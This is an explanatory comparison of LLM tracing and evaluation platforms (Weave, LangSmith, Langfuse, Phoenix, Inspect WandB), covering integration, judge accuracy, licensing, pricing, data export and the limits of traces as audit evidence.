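Suppose the shop built its support agent with LangChain, an open-source framework for combining models, prompts and tools. The company of the same name sells LangSmith, a platform for recording traces, running evaluations and scoring live traffic. LangSmith, a direct competitor to Weave, would be the obvious choice. The team could also consider Langfuse, Arize Phoenix or MLflow, which *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists as open-source tools.

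No independent test seems to have run these tools on the same application. The available comparisons come mostly from people with their own product, and they disagree even about which features the tools have. For instance, Langfuse says that both it and LangSmith can score live traffic, while *Traccia* (2026), a paper that presents a competing platform, credits Langfuse with only partial support for this.

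### Recording a LangChain application

LangSmith needs only an environment variable (a setting outside the code) to record a LangChain application, and even Langfuse counts this as an advantage. Weave needs one line of code, `weave.init`, and then automatically records LangChain's prompts, model calls and tools. Langfuse's *LangChain Tracing & LangGraph Integration* describes attaching a handler to LangChain's callbacks, the hooks that run at each step.

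Weights & Biases warns that a bug in LangChain can put asynchronous calls, which a program starts without waiting for earlier ones to finish, in the wrong order in a Weave trace. That could mislead someone checking whether the agent read the returns policy before it promised a refund. The company has submitted a fix. The bug is in LangChain's callback code, so the team should check for the same problem in Langfuse.

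The team can avoid much of this dependence on one maker's library by using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording and exporting traces from software. Weave, LangSmith and Langfuse all accept traces in this format, and Phoenix is built around it. Weave has separate addresses for its newer Agents view and older Traces view, and Weights & Biases says developers can send agent traces without installing Weave's own library. They must name a team and project, or Weave drops the spans. The older view also has a minor flaw: its chat display shows tool calls from OpenTelemetry as raw JSON.

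OpenTelemetry also lets the team try two tools at once. A program called a collector sits between the application and the tools, and Weights & Biases explains how it can forward the same traces to several of them. The team would learn more from two weeks of the shop's real traffic in both Weave and LangSmith than from any feature table. However, a span contains only what the recording code put into it, so Weave wouldn't get the function source code that it stores for an op.

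### LangSmith's trained judge

All three products offer LLM judges. Langfuse can also block a release automatically if an experiment's results are too poor, and LangSmith has queues for people to review traces by hand. The most distinctive recent addition is LangSmith's Perceived Error evaluator, a judge that LangChain trained solely to assess whether the user thinks the agent made a mistake.

That question is narrower than whether the user is happy. A customer who has to repeat her order number would count, but one who is angry about a cracked kettle wouldn't. This avoids one weakness of Weave's User Frustration signal, which anger about the kettle could set off.

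LangChain's *Building a 100x Cheaper Trace Judge with Fireworks* (2026) describes how the company trained an early version of the judge from Qwen-3.5-35B, an open model, using 707 conversations with an agent that answers questions about LangChain's documentation. LangChain then tested the judge on other conversations with that agent and on conversations from Fleet, its tool for building agents without code. A panel of models labelled each conversation, a second panel reviewed the cases where the first panel's models disagreed, and people decided any that were still unresolved.

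| Judge | Accuracy, documentation agent (178 conversations) | Accuracy, Fleet (184 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| Qwen after training | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.9% | 89.1% |

Training clearly improved Qwen, including on Fleet, which it wasn't trained on. The evidence that it beats larger models is much weaker. On Fleet, the trained judge got one more conversation right than Claude Opus and three more than GPT-5.5. On the documentation agent, GPT-5.5 got five more right than the trained judge, although LangChain says the trained judge did better.

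The accuracy figures also look better than they are because most conversations had no perceived error. Only 18% of the Fleet conversations had one, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 82% of the time, nearly as often as Qwen before training. LangChain doesn't report what share of the errors were caught or what share of the error-free conversations were wrongly flagged. Models also supplied the labels wherever a panel agreed, so the test partly measures agreement between models.

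The finished product came out in August. Broekhuizen, Karkhanis and Trivedy (2026), in *Introducing LangSmith Tuned Evaluators, starting with Perceived Error*, say that it beat every frontier model in LangChain's benchmark and cut evaluation costs by 82%. They don't give accuracy figures, so it is unclear whether the judge had improved since June or the benchmark was different.

The evaluator runs only after a conversation has at least two exchanges and has gone quiet, and it then finishes within 12 hours. It therefore can't work as a guardrail, and it never scores a conversation that the customer leaves after one bad answer. The June version also ignored tool calls, so like Weave's older signals, it could miss a failed refund unless the customer came back to complain.

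LangChain's *Pricing* lists Perceived Error at 1.5 cents per evaluation, so evaluating 3,000 conversations would cost $45 a day. The evaluator is in public beta for US customers on two of the paid plans. LangChain chooses the model and maintains the prompt, whereas a Weave user can edit the newer signals and pick the judge model. Perceived Error is still the better-documented starting point, since LangChain has at least published accuracy figures for an early version. With either product, the shop would have to check a sample by hand.

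### Licence, hosting and price

Weave is only partly open source. In October 2024, Weights & Biases listed the code repository under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets anyone use and change the code. But the library on the developer's machine is only a client that sends records to a Weights & Biases server. Developers need either an account with the company or a commercial licence to run the server privately.

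Running that server requires a Weave-enabled licence, an existing installation of Weights & Biases' main platform, a ClickHouse database and Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across a group of machines. Weights & Biases recommends at least three machines for reliability. The company also offers a free server for personal use, but it forbids corporate use and doesn't list Weave among the server's features. Weights & Biases' *Self-Managed infrastructure requirements* steers customers towards the company's own hosting.

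LangSmith's platform is proprietary, and LangChain allows self-hosting only on its Enterprise plan. Langfuse, which is now part of the database company ClickHouse, is the most permissive of the three. Langfuse's *Pricing* lists the core product as free to run under the MIT licence, with charges for extras such as audit logs and rules about how long to keep data. The shop would still have to run a ClickHouse database.

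LangSmith's hosted service charges for users and traces, while Langfuse's charges for every trace, span and score. Weave's hosted service charges for the amount of data it receives, according to Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone*.

| | Weave | LangSmith | Langfuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free each month | 1 GB | 5,000 traces | 50,000 units |
| Cheapest paid plan | from $60 a month | $39 per user a month | $29 a month |
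| Included in that plan | 1.5 GB | 10,000 traces | 100,000 units |
| Self-hosting for a business | commercial licence | Enterprise plan | free |

Langfuse calculates that five users with 500,000 traces a month, each containing ten spans and one score, would pay $621 a month for Langfuse and $3,895 for LangSmith. The LangSmith total uses a rate of half a cent per trace, which LangChain's pricing page doesn't list, and includes $1,250 for keeping traces beyond the standard 14 days. Langfuse concedes that its price advantage shrinks when traces contain more spans.

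Weave's bill for the same traffic would depend on trace size. At 10 kilobytes each, the traces would come to 5 GB and cost about $410 a month, since extra data costs 10 cents per megabyte. At 100 kilobytes each, the bill would be about $4,910. An agent's traces can easily reach the larger size because each request to the model usually repeats the conversation so far, and Weave records it every time. These figures assume the Pro plan, which is for organisations with fewer than 50 employees.

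The team should also check what the supplier may do with customers' messages. LangChain says on its pricing page that it doesn't train models on data that customers send to LangSmith. Langfuse says that from 1 December 2026 LangChain may train on data from self-serve plans unless the customer opts out. The pricing page may describe the terms that apply until then, so the team should read the current contract and check its settings.

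LangSmith is probably the easiest start for a small team that expects to stay with LangChain. *Agent System Operations*, a 2026 survey, credits it with particular strengths in debugging LangChain applications. Weave makes more sense for a team that trains its own models and already keeps its training records in Weights & Biases. Langfuse is the stronger candidate for a team that must keep its data on its own machines and can't afford an enterprise contract. Phoenix suits a team that already uses OpenTelemetry, and MLflow suits a team that already uses MLflow for conventional machine learning.

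### Sending Inspect evaluations to Weave

A safety researcher who writes evaluations in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework, already has a tool that runs and scores them. An Inspect task combines a dataset, a solver (the steps that produce an answer, such as an agent's loop) and a scorer. The researcher may still lack a convenient way to search hundreds of past runs and share them with colleagues.

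Inspect WandB is a Python library that sends Inspect's evaluation results to Weights & Biases. Its Weave integration is an optional extra, and once the researcher has set it up, the `inspect eval` command works as before. Inspect still calls the model and computes the scores, while Weave stores and displays them, so a faulty scorer would produce the same wrong score in both places.

Inspect WandB's *Tutorial* runs ten samples of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, on two models with one command. Weights & Biases' experiment tracker shows this as one run, but Weave shows two evaluations, one for each combination of model and task. Each evaluation has a trace tree with the solver steps, model calls and scoring operations for every sample. A researcher can open a model call to read the transcript, or edit the chat history and send it to another model.

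The list of evaluations shows average scores, token use and cost. The researcher can filter it, save a view or select two evaluations to compare. Ten samples are enough to demonstrate the screens but not to compare the models, because a score of eight out of ten has a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

The extension also saves the exact command, the state of the code and the versions of the installed packages, which helps a colleague repeat the run. The Weights & Biases record and the original Inspect log link to each other. These features are most useful to a team with many runs, while someone with a handful of logs on a laptop would gain little from them.

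Daniel Polatajko, Qi Guo and Matan Shtepel built Inspect WandB in a research programme at the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, with Justin Olive as their mentor. They thank Alex Remedios of the UK AI Security Institute and Sami Jawhar of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for early feedback. That feedback is evidence that people at both organisations tried the extension, but not that either organisation adopted it.

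Other researchers have combined Inspect with different tools. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents real AI research problems, keeps Inspect's transcripts and uses Langfuse to follow runs that last 12 to 24 hours. Its code replaces the standard OpenAI library with Langfuse's version before Inspect loads it, which is less tidy than using a ready-made extension.

Long transcripts can also use up Weave's free allowance of 1 GB a month, which 500 transcripts of 2 MB each would fill. Academic institutions get up to 25 GB a month free for research unconnected to a for-profit company, but an independent safety group might not qualify. Some groups won't want to keep transcripts of dangerous tasks on a supplier's server.

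### Getting the history out again

In October 2026 Keith Townsend argued in The CTO Advisor that a customer's experiment history and evaluation datasets accumulate in Forge, CoreWeave's newer development environment, and stay there when the customer moves its computing elsewhere. He thought this would make customers reluctant to leave, though he doubted it would protect CoreWeave from competitors for long. He didn't discuss Weave by name, but his objection applies to any tool of this kind.

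Weave customers can export some or all of their calls from the website, or fetch them with Python, TypeScript or a web request. Because Weave records an evaluation as a trace, they can export the scores of individual rows in the same way. A separate service returns totals such as cost and token use, but each request covers at most 31 days.

Another tool could read scores exported from Weave, but the team would probably have to rebuild its monitors, its saved views, and the links between each score and the versions of the function and dataset used to produce it. Weave's export guide covers only calls, so a team that records conversations in the newer Agents view should try exporting some before it has a year's worth.

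Langfuse's advice to customers leaving LangSmith supports Townsend's point. Langfuse is a competitor eager to help them move, yet it advises them to redirect only new traces, copy their datasets and prompts, and leave the old traces in LangSmith until they expire.

The Inspect researcher has less to worry about, because Inspect writes its own log files and Weave only holds a copy. The shop could get similar protection by having its OpenTelemetry collector also send every trace to storage the shop controls. Keeping test datasets outside Weave would also be wise, since they are small and took the most human effort to make.

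### What a trace can't prove

Several papers from 2026 argue that ordinary traces are weak evidence of what an agent did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), which is unrelated to Weave, distinguishes between what an application reports and what can be observed at the operating-system level. A trace can include a command that the agent issued without proving that the command ran. The command may also have changed files that don't appear in the trace.

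Wong and Chen checked the documentation of Weave, LangSmith, Langfuse, Phoenix and AgentOps in September 2026. They found no built-in way to observe the operating system independently in any of the five, although a developer could add operating system data. They also point to a gap in Weave's support for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Weave can record both the agent's side and the tool's side, but doesn't join them into one trace unless the developer passes identifying information between them.

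Their own system fills some of these gaps, but it slowed three test programs by 62% to 409% and can miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. Few companies would accept these drawbacks for live traffic, though a researcher might for a short evaluation.

*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviews the documentation of 11 tools, including Weave, as of June 2026. None of them offered a cryptographic way to detect changes to stored traces, a way to reconstruct a past run from sealed evidence, or proof that a secret had been removed. Weave can redact personal data, but redaction doesn't prove to an auditor that the stored record no longer contains that data.

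He chose those criteria himself, built NovaFabric to meet them, and didn't test the other tools. NovaFabric detected all three kinds of tampering in his tests, but when it replayed ten runs with stored model responses, only two of the runs that used tools finished. A seal shows only that a record hasn't changed since someone signed it, so whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record.

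*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers can add an agent's reasoning to LangSmith or Langfuse traces, but argues that each team does so in its own way, which makes it hard to compare many runs. Weave probably has the same problem, because developers can attach whatever fields they like. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies and found that logs often lack information about an agent's permissions. They also point out that later analysis can't recover information that wasn't recorded.

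How much this matters depends on the use. An ordinary trace is enough to find out why the agent asked for the same order number twice. If a customer disputes whether she received a refund, the shop should check its payment provider's records, which the agent can't edit. The safety researcher can likewise check the agent's account of what it did against the test environment's files and network logs.
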